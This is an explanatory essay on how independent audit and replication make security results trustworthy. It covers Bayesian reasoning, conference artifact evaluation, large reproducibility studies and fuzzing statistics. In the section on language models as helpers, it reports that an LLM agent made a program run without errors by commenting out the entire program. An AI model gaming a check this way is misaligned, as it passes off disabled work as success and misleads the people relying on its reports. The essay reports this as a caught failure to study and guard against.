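# Independent audit and replication as sources of trust in security research

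## Why an outside check makes a security result more believable

Independent audit and replication both test a finding without relying on the word of the people who announced it. In an audit, an outsider examines a product, an organisation or a claim against stated criteria. In a replication, other researchers test the same claim themselves. Accountants were examining the books of companies they did not work for, and laboratories were repeating one another's measurements, before computing existed.

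Computer security is the study of how attackers break into software, hardware and networks, and how defenders keep them out. Much of what the public hears about it comes from people with a stake in the results. A university group with a new way of detecting malicious software wants a conference to accept its paper. A vendor that describes how strong its product is wants to sell it. An AI company that reports how many software flaws its model found has customers, investors and regulators among its readers. Their findings may well be right, but a reader who has only the announcement cannot tell how the source would have presented a worse result.

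### Terms

The code, data and instructions behind a paper's results are its *artifact*. *Reproduction* means that other people get the same result using the original code and data. *Replication* means that other people test the same claim with new data, new runs or their own implementation. These definitions are close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines replicability in terms of studies that each obtain their own data.

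Reproduction and replication catch different faults. Reproduction can expose a missing file, an unreported setting or a figure that the code never produced. But a program with a bug will print the same wrong number on every machine, so a reproduction will confirm that number. To find the bug, somebody usually has to write the program again or test the claim on other data. A finding can also replicate even if nobody can get the original code to run. In *SoK*, a survey of thirty years of writing on the subject, Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues criticize earlier schemes for treating reproduction and replication as levels of a single scale when they control for different things.

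Some older papers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with their meanings swapped. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the confusion to two traditions. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same input, a job so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". In analytical chemistry, reproducibility was more demanding and required agreement between different staff in different laboratories with different glassware. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers with checked artifacts, adopted the second usage in 2016. It later swapped the terms to match the other sciences, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. So when ACM's superseded *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) opens with the principle that a result is not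 fully established "unless it can be independently reproduced", it means what is now called replication.

Researchers still use "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. Olszewski (2024), in *Well, It Worked on My Computer*, reports that economists and political scientists use the words interchangeably. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as agreement with replication studies. From here on, reproduction means using the original code and data, and replication means using new code, new data, or both.

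An *evaluation* is a test of what a system does, whoever runs it. An *audit* is an outside examination of claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. *Certification* is an authorised body's formal statement that a product meets a standard.

Who does the checking matters as much as what they do. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for such terms, distinguishes three parties. The first party makes or provides the thing under examination. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party. ISO/IEC calls a maker's own attestation that its product meets a standard a declaration, and reserves the word certification for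 third parties. It also separates independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias. A vendor's competitor, for example, is independent of the vendor, but few people would call it impartial.

### What is peculiar to security

Attackers, unlike chemicals, change their behaviour in response to published research. Security researchers therefore state a *threat model*, an account of what the attacker knows and can do, and their results hold only against that attacker. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to watch intruders. Someone who repeats a honeypot study years later may face intruders who have learned to recognise decoys, so the repeat can fail even if the first study was sound. A defence can also pass every repeat of its original test and still fail against the first attacker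 who studies it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues formally that one break-in shows a system is insecure, but no period of peaceful use shows it is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password might be good enough, or nobody may have tried to break it. The value of a report that no flaw was found therefore depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools. If a second team also finds nothing, how much that adds depends on whether it looked in places the first team did not.

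Mathematical proof helps less than one might hope, because every security proof starts from assumptions about the attacker. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that how well those assumptions fit the world is an empirical question. For example, DFC, a candidate cipher in the contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, came with a proof that it resisted certain attacks under a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then attacked weakened versions of it using methods the model did not cover. DFC's designers, quoted in the US standards agency NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, conceded that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that the proof still added something.

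Authors can also offer the wrong kind of evidence without noticing. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited two security claims from each of twelve studies of schemes that derive secret keys from biological material. Of the 24 claims, 14 had no adequate support, 10 had partial support and none had full support. Several of the studies presented passing a battery of randomness tests as a sign of cryptographic strength. But an output can look random and still be easy to recreate for someone who knows how it was generated, so repeating the same tests independently would not have shown whether the schemes were secure.

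Security researchers can have honest reasons to withhold exactly what a replicator needs. Releasing all the data from a physics experiment usually harms nobody, but releasing a working attack gives it to criminals, who can use it for as long as some users have not installed the fix. Sometimes the data themselves are dangerous to release. Olszewski and colleagues mention a study that collected over 400,000 text messages from public online gateways to examine login codes. Releasing the collection could have exposed phone numbers, codes and private messages. A researcher with a weak result can give the same reasons for withholding material, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

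### How far a check should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how much an outside check should change confidence in a result. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio* (also called the Bayes factor), which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

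new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company says that its tool finds a class of software flaw that rival tools miss. Before seeing any results, a reader gives the claim a 30% chance, or odds of 0.43 (0.3/0.7). The company then publishes a favourable internal report. Such a report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The ratio is only two because a company with a mediocre tool would often produce a favourable report too. The report therefore doubles the odds to 0.86, which raises the probability to 46%.

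Now suppose an outside team tests the tool on software the team chose, and the tool passes. If a good tool would pass this test 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, a good tool is eight times as likely to pass, and the probability that this tool is good rises to 87%.

Suppose instead the outside team borrows the company's test files, and the company had unknowingly tuned its tool to them. A good tool still passes 80% of the time, but a bad one now passes 50%. The ratio of these pass rates drops to 1.6, and the reader ends up 58% confident that the tool is good.

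| Evidence so far (invented numbers) | Ratio of the latest item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Internal report | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Internal report, then independent replication | 8 | 6.86 | 87% |
| Internal report, then replication with the same flaw | 1.6 | 1.37 | 58% |

Both outside teams did honest work and reported a success. One success is stronger evidence than the other only because a false claim would have been less likely to pass that team's test. An independent test is informative because the claim could fail it. If the tool had failed the first team's test, the reader's confidence in the claim would have fallen from 46% to 16%, based on the same figures.

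A company can make up for weak checks by collecting more of them only if the checks err independently. Their ratios can then be multiplied, so five successes with a ratio of 1.6 outweigh one with a ratio of eight. *A defense of Columbo (and of the use of Bayesian inference in forensics)* (2010) shows that in criminal evidence, ten independent clues with a ratio of ten each are as strong as one clue with a ratio of ten billion, whereas correlated clues have to be counted as a single joint item. If the company's test files are flawed, a second team that uses them will be misled much as the first was, and its success adds almost nothing. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which is about evidence for consciousness, illustrates this with two newspapers that rewrote the same wire report. They are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, though not by as much as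 their number suggests.

Having checks whose errors are independent matters more than having many checks, because ten teams that all make the same mistake make a result little more believable than one team does.

The same arithmetic is a reason for patience with failed replications. In an appendix to their 2019 report, the National Academies consider hypotheses that have a 30% chance of being true before they are tested. The study of each one just reaches the usual threshold of significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong one time in twenty. Even on assumptions generous to the studies, only about 62% of these hypotheses would be true. A replication failure rate of around 40% would therefore be expected even without fraud or sloppiness.

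Nobody can measure these ratios for a real press release, but the exercise suggests asking, for any check, how likely it would be to give the same result if the claim were false.

### Independence of money, method, data and publication

"Independent" is an imprecise word, and engineers who depend on outside checking have had to specify what it covers. A committee that reviewed NASA's Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s called for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers in its chapter *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, published by the National Academies. For published security results, it is more useful to distinguish four kinds of independence: in money, method, data and the right to publish.

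Money is an obvious threat to a checker's independence. The Shuttle committee wanted the checkers' budget to be controlled from outside the organisations that built the software, so that nobody could divert the funds halfway through or pressure the team. An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient, even if it never acts on that reason.

Independence of method means that the checkers use their own tools and form their own view of the problem. The committee worried that shared compilers and simulators could mask errors, and it wanted extra tests of any tools that had to be shared. NASA later wrote in its software handbook that outside checkers found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA credits new analysis approaches, tools and perspectives. A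 change of method rules out a faulty tool as the source of a result, but it doesn't rule out a bad sample.

Outside checkers need their own data to catch errors in the original data. A team may write a malware detector from scratch, but if it tests the detector on the collection everybody else uses, the test will contain every wrong label in that collection.

The right to publish is the least visible of the four, and it can undo the others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In the invented example, suppose the company commissions five separate tests, each as good as the independent one above, then publishes one favourable report and withholds the rest. A bad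 tool passes a single test 10% of the time but passes at least one of five 41% of the time, while a good tool is almost certain to pass at least one. Even if all five testers are honest, the ratio falls from eight to about 2.4. A reader who knew of the arrangement should be only 68% confident that the tool is good, but one who did not know would be 87% confident.

A check can be independent in some ways but not others. An unpaid academic who works from the vendor's dataset is financially independent but still relies on the vendor for data. A well-paid laboratory may use its own tools and samples but need the client's permission to publish anything.

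Independence also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further the checkers were from the development team, the longer their findings took to reach it. Outsiders also have to learn the system first, which can take a good part of the budget on a large system.

### Relying on an internal account

An *internal account* is an organisation's report of its own result, without enough evidence for others to check it. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about AI systems rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. An internal account can therefore mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

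Failed attempts are usually the first thing left out of a report. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of a lucky success on each run, then twenty runs will produce at least one success 64% of the time, and a report that describes only the successful run will look impressive. Reports also tend to omit denominators. Finding 300 flaws is much more impressive if the tool raised 320 alarms than if it raised 30,000. The count also depends on how a company defines a vulnerability, which may include every crash or only the flaws that an attacker could use. A reader would also want to know whether the system had the source code, whether the usual defences were switched on, how many tries it got and whether a person gave it hints.

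Staff who want to be honest may still miss these gaps. The Shuttle committee thought a company's own checking team was especially prone to errors of omission because it shares the developers' environment and culture. The committee also warned that pressure from colleagues could delay bad news. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow a review or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

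Internal results are still useful evidence. Insiders can see training records, logs and unreleased systems, and they often know the technology better than anyone the company could hire to check it. The Shuttle committee acknowledged that in-house checkers cost less and need less time to learn the system. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge the risk. A test of the public product also reveals little about a more dangerous version that the company uses only in-house. An outside check with poor access may therefore be weaker evidence than a careful internal one.

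Some details should also stay secret. A company that has found a flaw in widely used software cannot responsibly describe it until it is fixed. AI developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If full publication were required in cases like these, the work would either not be done or not be reported.

Internal accounts also vary a good deal in credibility. A company's report that its own product failed is more credible than a boast, because the company had reason to hide the failure. A claim to have broken something can sometimes come with a demonstration that outsiders can judge without learning the method. A company can also publish a *hash commitment*, a fingerprint of a secret text that lets others check later that nobody has changed the text.

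The usual compromise is to let a few outsiders see the confidential material and tell the public what they concluded. Companies routinely do this with financial auditors and with penetration testers, specialists who attack a client's systems with its permission. The public still doesn't see the evidence and relies on the auditor instead of the company, so it needs to know who paid the auditor, whose tools and data the auditor used, and whether the auditor was free to publish unfavorable findings.

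## Re-running the code behind published security papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and many security conferences now ask volunteers to reproduce the results of accepted papers, a process called *artifact evaluation*. The volunteers get the code and data from the authors, try to run the code, and award badges that authors can print on the paper's front page.

The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE tried artifact evaluation in 2011 (*Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, 2026). Two security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, set up evaluation committees in 2017. USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, followed in 2020. In *How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2025), Klemmer, Schmüser and colleagues looked at twelve venues that publish research on how people deal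 with security and privacy. Six offered artifact evaluation by 2024, mostly as an option.

### From submission to badge

USENIX Security has some of the stricter rules. For its 2026 edition, authors had to give reviewers an anonymous link to their artifact or explain why they could not share it. Authors notified of conditional acceptance on December 4, 2025 had a week to put the artifact in a permanent public archive. The conference does not accept GitHub for this purpose. Committee members then checked that the archive contained everything the authors had promised, and a paper that failed the check lost its place at the conference.

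In late January, two weeks after the final papers were due, authors could choose to submit the artifact for further evaluation. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* required them to add a short appendix listing the paper's major claims and explaining how to reproduce each one. At least two committee members tried to follow it. These members knew who the authors were but stayed anonymous, and they had about four weeks to exchange messages with the authors and get problems fixed. Decisions came on March 11, almost two months after the paper's text was final.

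The rules account for volunteers' limited time. NDSS, another of the four leading conferences, starts its evaluation with a "kick-the-tires" stage, in which evaluators check that they can open the artifact and run a small example. In its *Call for Artifacts*, NDSS asks for experiments that take at most a day on an ordinary desktop computer. Authors whose experiments take longer have to design a smaller version and justify it. The committee refuses pen-and-paper proofs because evaluators lack the time, and often the expertise, to check them.

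Authors choose which badges to apply for. The definitions below follow USENIX Security's *Badges*.

| Badge | What evaluators must confirm | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can retrieve the promised artifact from a permanent archive | The code may not work at all |
| Functional | The artifact is documented, contains the key components and runs | The output may not match the paper |
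| Reproduced | Evaluators obtained the main results, within an allowed tolerance | The code or data may contain an error that every run repeats |

Evaluators at NDSS 2026 examined 114 artifacts and judged 112 available, 97 functional and 70 reproduced, according to secartifacts' *Results*, a public list of outcomes. An artifact missing one of these badges did not necessarily fail, since some authors did not request all three.

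Committee members are volunteers, so the authors do not pay them. But they have almost no independence of method or data. They run the authors' code on the authors' data to check the claims that the authors listed, sometimes on the authors' own machine over the internet. They can, however, examine proprietary files, or attacks that the authors are not yet free to publish. An artifact that stays private can still earn the functional and reproduced badges, but readers then have to rely on the committee's judgment.

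### Ten years of machine-learning code

Most of the security code that researchers have published was never reviewed by a committee. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues at the University of Florida spent eight person-years finding out how much of it works for *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023). They selected the 744 papers published from 2013 to 2022 at the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, NDSS, CCS and IEEE S&P) that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance. They expected machine-learning results to be easier to reproduce than those in, say, wireless security, because machine learning rarely needs special equipment.

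The team looked for code by following links in the papers, searching the web for the titles and checking the authors' websites. They found it for 298 papers, or 40%. Some of the other papers linked to an empty repository or promised code that had still not appeared years later. About 36% of the papers relied on data that their authors had collected but not released, and nine in ten of those didn't explain why.

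The team then tried to run all 298 artifacts. They followed the instructions that came with the code, allowing an hour for setup and repairs and up to ten hours for any model training. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. A second person reviewed each outcome, and when attempts differed, the team kept the most favourable one.

| Outcome for the 298 artifacts | Share |
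|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran, but lacked necessary inputs or useful output | 18% |
| Ran and gave different results | 4% |
| Ran and gave the same results | 20% |

The paper gives the proportion that ran as 44% in one place and 42% in another, so the shares do not quite add up. Either way, the team reproduced the results of about 60 papers, or 8% of the original 744.

Only 4% of the artifacts ran and contradicted the paper. When the team got a result it could compare with the paper's, the two matched about five times in six. For the great majority of papers, the team got no such result, so those papers may be right or wrong. The code that nobody could run may well be worse than the code that ran. Some of the failures also reflect the team's own limits, since a few models needed months of training.

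Olszewski and colleagues describe five common causes of failure:

- **Software packages.** Authors did not record which versions of other people's software they had used, and newer versions broke the code. Artifacts as recent as 2022 still relied on a version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that the standard installer no longer offered.
- **Missing files.** Code called functions or trained models that were not in the repository.
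- **Poor instructions.** In 13% of artifacts the instruction file held nothing but a title. One repository had more than 70 files and no directions, and its main program was commented out, meaning that its author had marked the code so that the computer would skip it.
- **Special hardware.** One well-documented artifact came without its data, and collecting the data again required a $1,000 oscilloscope.
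- **Code released for another purpose.** Many repositories held a demonstration or a tool and no way to regenerate the paper's numbers. One paper claimed a gain in performance, but its code printed only "DONE!".

Most of these are failures of housekeeping, and a few hours of work before publication would have prevented many of them.

### Whether the committees helped

The Florida team reached two separate conclusions about evaluation committees, one about whether authors release code and the other about whether the released code works.

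The team compared the share of papers that released code before 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, with the share from 2020 on. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The team concluded that committees had "yet to achieve their intended goals", which seems too strong. The comparison used ten years of data, and only one of the four conferences had a committee at any point in that period, so a real effect at USENIX Security could easily have gone undetected.

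The team checked whether code from USENIX Security papers published from 2020 to 2022 worked. Evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, but there were too few for a significance test. The committee's work may explain only part of the difference. Evaluators help repair the artifacts they receive, but authors with tidy code are probably also more willing to submit it. The team also followed the published instructions for 19 evaluated artifacts and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most disagreements came from outdated packages or from files that only the committee had been allowed to open.

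Later papers have blurred the two findings. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, write that committees brought no statistically significant improvement in "availability or functionality", although the original team ran no such test on functionality. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite the same study as showing that evaluation improves success rates in general, although the team saw that pattern at only one conference and did not test it for significance.

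Two years later, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*. They examined 2,009 papers from two conferences with artifact evaluation committees, ACSAC and WiSec, and two without, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P. They found 579 artifacts and got 35% of them to run. Only 3.9% of all the papers had an artifact that reproduced the published results, even with a tolerance of 10%. WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from the conferences without committees. At ACSAC, where more than 90% of artifacts went through evaluation, the evaluated ones ran more often, and this time the difference was statistically significant. A committee is evidently not enough by itself. It may help once most authors use it, but one successful conference is weak evidence for that.

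### Badge-holding code after publication

Code that ran for an evaluation committee may not run for others a few years later. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 artifacts from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference. Some dated from 2020 and the rest from a more recent year. All had top badges, which meant that evaluators had once used them to obtain the key results of the accompanying papers.

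The researchers acted as newcomers who wanted to build on the work. They had to find the artifact, check that it was complete, recreate its software environment, and install and run it from the published instructions. They could search the web and ask AI chatbots for help but could not contact the authors, and they generally stopped after an hour. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, gives the counts:

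| Stage | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Held a top badge | 97 |
| Could still be found, with all key components | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

Mirkovic and colleagues managed to reuse 44% of the artifacts. That is no better than the share of mostly unevaluated code that ran in the Florida team's 2023 study, but the tests were different. Mirkovic's team ruled out anything that needed unusual resources, whereas the Florida team used special hardware when it was available. Of the 62 artifacts Mirkovic's team tried to run, 69% worked.

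Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later. A badge is therefore evidence that two or more outsiders got the published result at the time of evaluation, even if nobody can repeat it today. In *Living Artifacts* (2026), Mirkovic and Balenson argue that evaluation has made artifacts better and more available but has not yet led other researchers to reuse them more. They would like researchers to keep maintaining code after publication, as open-source programmers do, while an archive preserves the original version.

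### Language models as helpers

Evaluation takes a lot of skilled labour, and conferences receive more papers every year. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tried to hand some of the work to language models. One model read the paper and the instructions and estimated whether the code was likely to run. A second model worked as an agent, typing commands into an isolated computer environment, reading the error messages and trying again until the program ran or it had nothing left to try. The researchers checked the models' results against the Florida team's records.

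The combined system was right about 72% of the time on 126 papers. A program that always answered "does not run" would have scored 74%, because that share of the papers had code that did not run straight away for the Florida team. Of the 20 artifacts the system classified as runnable, the Florida team had run nine without repairs. Some of the other 11 may have been successes too, since the agent was allowed to fix things and the answer key counted only code that ran as supplied. On a larger set of 311 papers, the agent set up 28% of the artifacts that had worked straight away for the Florida team.

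Another tool looked for ten known flaws in the design of machine-learning studies, such as testing only under laboratory conditions. It detected seven of them with at least 90% accuracy, but the researchers had only 30 labelled papers and used ten of them to set up the tool. If the result holds on more papers, this could be the most useful part of the system, because re-running code does not reveal a badly designed experiment.

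During development, the agent once got a program to run without errors by commenting out the entire program. The researchers noticed and changed the agent's instructions. If a conference let an agent award badges for error-free runs, it could award one to a program disabled in the same way, so someone would still have to check that the output is meaningful.

These results are weak evidence about current models, because the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the other tools used an even smaller one. Rani and Rossow tested newer models on a related task, deciding whether a scanner's warnings about insecure code in research artifacts were real concerns or false alarms. On 250 warnings that the researchers had labelled, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 was right 94.4% of the time. The same agent using GLM-5.2 was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for calling every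 warning a false alarm. Accuracy depends heavily on the model, so a conference would need to test its checker before relying on it.

### Whether working code supports the claim

Reproducing a paper's results perfectly does not establish that its claim is true. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) shows how large this gap can be in research where AI agents try to confirm known software flaws by triggering them. Of the 18 artifacts Chen examined, 10 ran as supplied. Chen also examined a benchmark of 102 flaws. Most of its test scripts were supposed to give a signal, such as a crash, when they triggered the flaw.

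A signal of this kind should disappear once the flaw is fixed. Chen reached a verdict on 30 cases by running the script on a repaired version of the software, and the signal remained in 20 of them. One script was meant to exploit a flaw in how OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, handles a malformed message. Instead of sending such a message, the script called an OpenSSL function with an empty argument, which crashed the repaired version too. An evaluator who ran this script on the vulnerable version would have seen the crash that the authors promised.

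Chen worked alone, took the cases from a single benchmark and calls the results exploratory, so the two-thirds failure rate may not hold elsewhere. But the OpenSSL script was faulty regardless of the overall rate.

Keita and Homan point out that a functional badge shows that code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Authors could submit working code and report figures from a luckier run, or invent them. Keita and Homan want conferences to require what they call nonrepudiable results, in which the published numbers are tied to a particular run by a record that authors cannot later alter or deny.

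K-Veritas is a tool that records a program's run in a form others can check. A paper's author puts two words in front of the usual command, and the tool records the program's output, its processor and memory activity, and fingerprints of the source files. It then condenses the record into one short fingerprint and sends that to an outside service, which signs it with a key the author never holds. The service does not see the data. Anyone can check the signature afterwards, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. The tool also counts failed and interrupted runs, so an author who ran the program twenty times under K-Veritas cannot present the best run as the only one.

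The guarantee has limits, most of which Keita and Homan acknowledge. An author can experiment without the tool and switch it on only for the final run. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the tool false readings, and anyone who stole the signing key could certify anything. Keita and Homan reply that cheating now takes only a text editor, whereas under their scheme it would take real computation or a serious break-in. That is a fair answer about fraud, but the scheme would not catch honest mistakes. The tool would record the OpenSSL script's crash, and the service would sign the record.

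The proposal also adds less when a paper already has a reproduced badge. If evaluators ran the code and got the main results, it matters much less whether the authors' own run took place as described. The proposal would be most useful for papers that no committee has examined, and for experiments too long or too expensive for volunteers to repeat.

Some researchers answer that artifact evaluation was never meant to verify claims. Keita and Homan themselves report that a 2023 panel at HotOS, an operating systems workshop, took this view. The panelists wanted evaluators to check that others can obtain and reuse an artifact, not whether its exact numbers match. The timing of most evaluations fits this view, since they start after a paper has been accepted and can hardly influence that decision.

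The reply works for the available and functional badges, which don't cover a paper's conclusions, but it works less well for the reproduced badge. USENIX Security says the aim of that badge is to generate results such that "the main claims of the paper are validated", and a reader who takes those words literally will think the evaluators checked more than they did. A more accurate label would be "Reproduced with the authors' code and data".

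Testing the claim itself requires a replication, which may be harder to publish at USENIX Security in the future. The conference began inviting replication studies for its 2025 edition, but USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 edition lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes.

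## Repeating security experiments with new runs and new data

A replication can give a different result from the original study even if nobody made a mistake. The first result may have been due to chance, or what was studied may have changed since. Fuzzing research shows how much chance can affect results, and studies of code that programmers share online show how results can change over time.

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it fails. Most fuzzers start from a few example files, called *seeds*, and alter them at random. The fuzzer runs the program on each altered file and keeps the file if it causes something new, such as reaching code that no earlier file reached. It then alters the kept files too. A lucky change in the first few minutes can give the fuzzer access to a large new part of the program, so two runs of the same fuzzer can soon diverge.

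Repeated runs can give very different results. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 runs of AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, on Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files. Each run used the same settings and lasted 23 hours. The worst found one unique bug signature and the best found 13.

### How many runs it takes to compare two fuzzers

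Suppose a researcher runs a new fuzzer and an old one once each on ten programs, and the new one finds more bugs on eight of them. Even a result this lopsided could be luck. If the fuzzers are equally good and never tie, the new one has an even chance of winning on each program. The ten comparisons can then come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 56 of those give the new fuzzer eight or more wins (45 with eight, ten with nine and one with ten). It would do this well by luck about 5.5% of the time.

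The remedy is to run both fuzzers many times on each program. A *significance test* then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the fuzzers were equally good. Fuzzing researchers mostly use the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. Unlike some other tests, it does not assume that the results follow a bell curve.

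With only three runs of each fuzzer, the test can never give a p-value below the usual threshold of 5%. The two fuzzers can share the six places in the ranking in 20 ways, and in two of those, one fuzzer takes the top three places. Equally good fuzzers will therefore produce such a result 10% of the time. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, give an example in which one fuzzer scores about 1,000 on all three runs and the other about 1,200. The test cannot confirm this difference, however obvious, because it uses only the order of the results. With four runs each, the p-value can fall to 2.9%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend ten runs or more.

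Researchers report an *effect size* to show how big a difference is, which a p-value does not measure. A common one in fuzzing, called A12, is the probability that a random run of one fuzzer beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. In the three-run example, A12 is 1, the maximum, even though the difference is not significant. With a few thousand runs, a difference with an A12 of 0.52 could be significant, though few users would care about it.

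### AFL against AFLFast

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues showed that researchers were largely ignoring these problems. Of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed, 17 did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred that each used only one. Most of the others compared averages without reporting how much the results varied.

The team then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, the most common baseline of the period, with AFLFast, a newer fuzzer built on it. They generally ran each set-up at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. A researcher who had made only those two runs would have wrongly concluded that AFL was better, since AFLFast's median was more than twice AFL's.

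| Program and seeds | Hours | AFL, median crashes | AFLFast, median crashes | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm, empty file | 24 | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
| nm, one small valid file | 24 | 23 | 24 | No |
| nm, three sampled files | 6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| nm, three sampled files | 24 | 14 | 8 | Yes |
| gif2png, empty file | 24 | 39 | 51 | No |
| FFmpeg, empty file | 24 | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |

AFLFast's big lead on nm disappeared when the researchers replaced the empty seed with a small valid file. With three sampled files, AFLFast was significantly ahead after 6 hours and significantly behind after 24. More runs with the empty seed would not have revealed this, because they only measure how much results vary by chance under that one set of conditions.

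Counting crashes was misleading too. AFL treats two crashes as different if the program took different routes through its code, but one bug can cause crashes by many routes. The researchers applied all the later fixes made by the developers of a program called cxxfilt, and found that nine patches eliminated all 57,142 "unique" crashes. AFLFast had found far more crashes than AFL, but it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

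The original AFLFast paper had used an empty seed, and Klees and colleagues got much the same result with an empty seed on the same family of programs. Their findings did not refute the paper, but they showed that AFLFast's advantage was narrower than a reader might have assumed.

### Eight fuzzing papers examined again

Schloegel and colleagues checked whether later researchers had taken the advice. They reviewed 150 papers, chosen at random from 289 that appeared at seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. In 63% of them the authors used no statistical test, and in another 15% they used the Mann–Whitney test with five runs or fewer.

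Many authors relied on newly found bugs as evidence instead. In 59 of the papers, they claimed CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 of these entries and found that only 43% were valid and had been acknowledged or fixed by the software's maintainers. Maintainers had ignored 20%, 11% were invalid, and the rest were still closed to the public.

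The team then picked eight papers for closer study. Five had earned badges from artifact evaluation committees, though none for reproduced results.

| Fuzzer | What the paper offered | What the second team found |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | A way to find memory-exhaustion bugs | The claimed crashes in one program needed an undocumented cut in its memory limit. On three programs it found three bugs and AFL found four |
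| SoFi | Vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines | Missing code prevented a re-run. Developers had rejected all seven reports about current browser engines, but confirmed some about other programs |
| DARWIN | The best code coverage on 15 of 19 programs | The best on 4 of 18 |
| FuzzJIT | 16–33% more coverage than a rival, Fuzzilli | 2–12% less coverage |
| EcoFuzz | More program paths from fewer executions | Less coverage of code branches than its rivals in nearly every comparison |
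| PolyFuzz | Fuzzing of programs written in several languages | The released seeds gave it a head start. Missing code prevented a full comparison |
| Firm-AFL | Faster fuzzing of device software | Partly confirmed, but the baseline did better in one case |
| FishFuzz | More coverage than AFL++ | On one program, a lead of 8.4% fell to 1.7% under neutral measurement |

DARWIN, Firm-AFL and FishFuzz kept some of their advantage, but FuzzJIT lost all of its own. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the FuzzJIT paper compared its new tool with an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but they could not confirm this because the FuzzJIT team did not reply. The EcoFuzz team did reply, and said it had aimed for paths per execution, not branches over time. Schloegel and colleagues did not test that claim, so it may well hold.

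Few of these failures were due to bad luck. The FishFuzz paper, for example, measured every fuzzer's coverage with a copy of the program that also counted added error-checking code. Only FishFuzz saved inputs for reaching that extra code, which raised its measured coverage in a way the other fuzzers could not match. It would have had this advantage in every run, so a hundred runs would have made the result look more certain.

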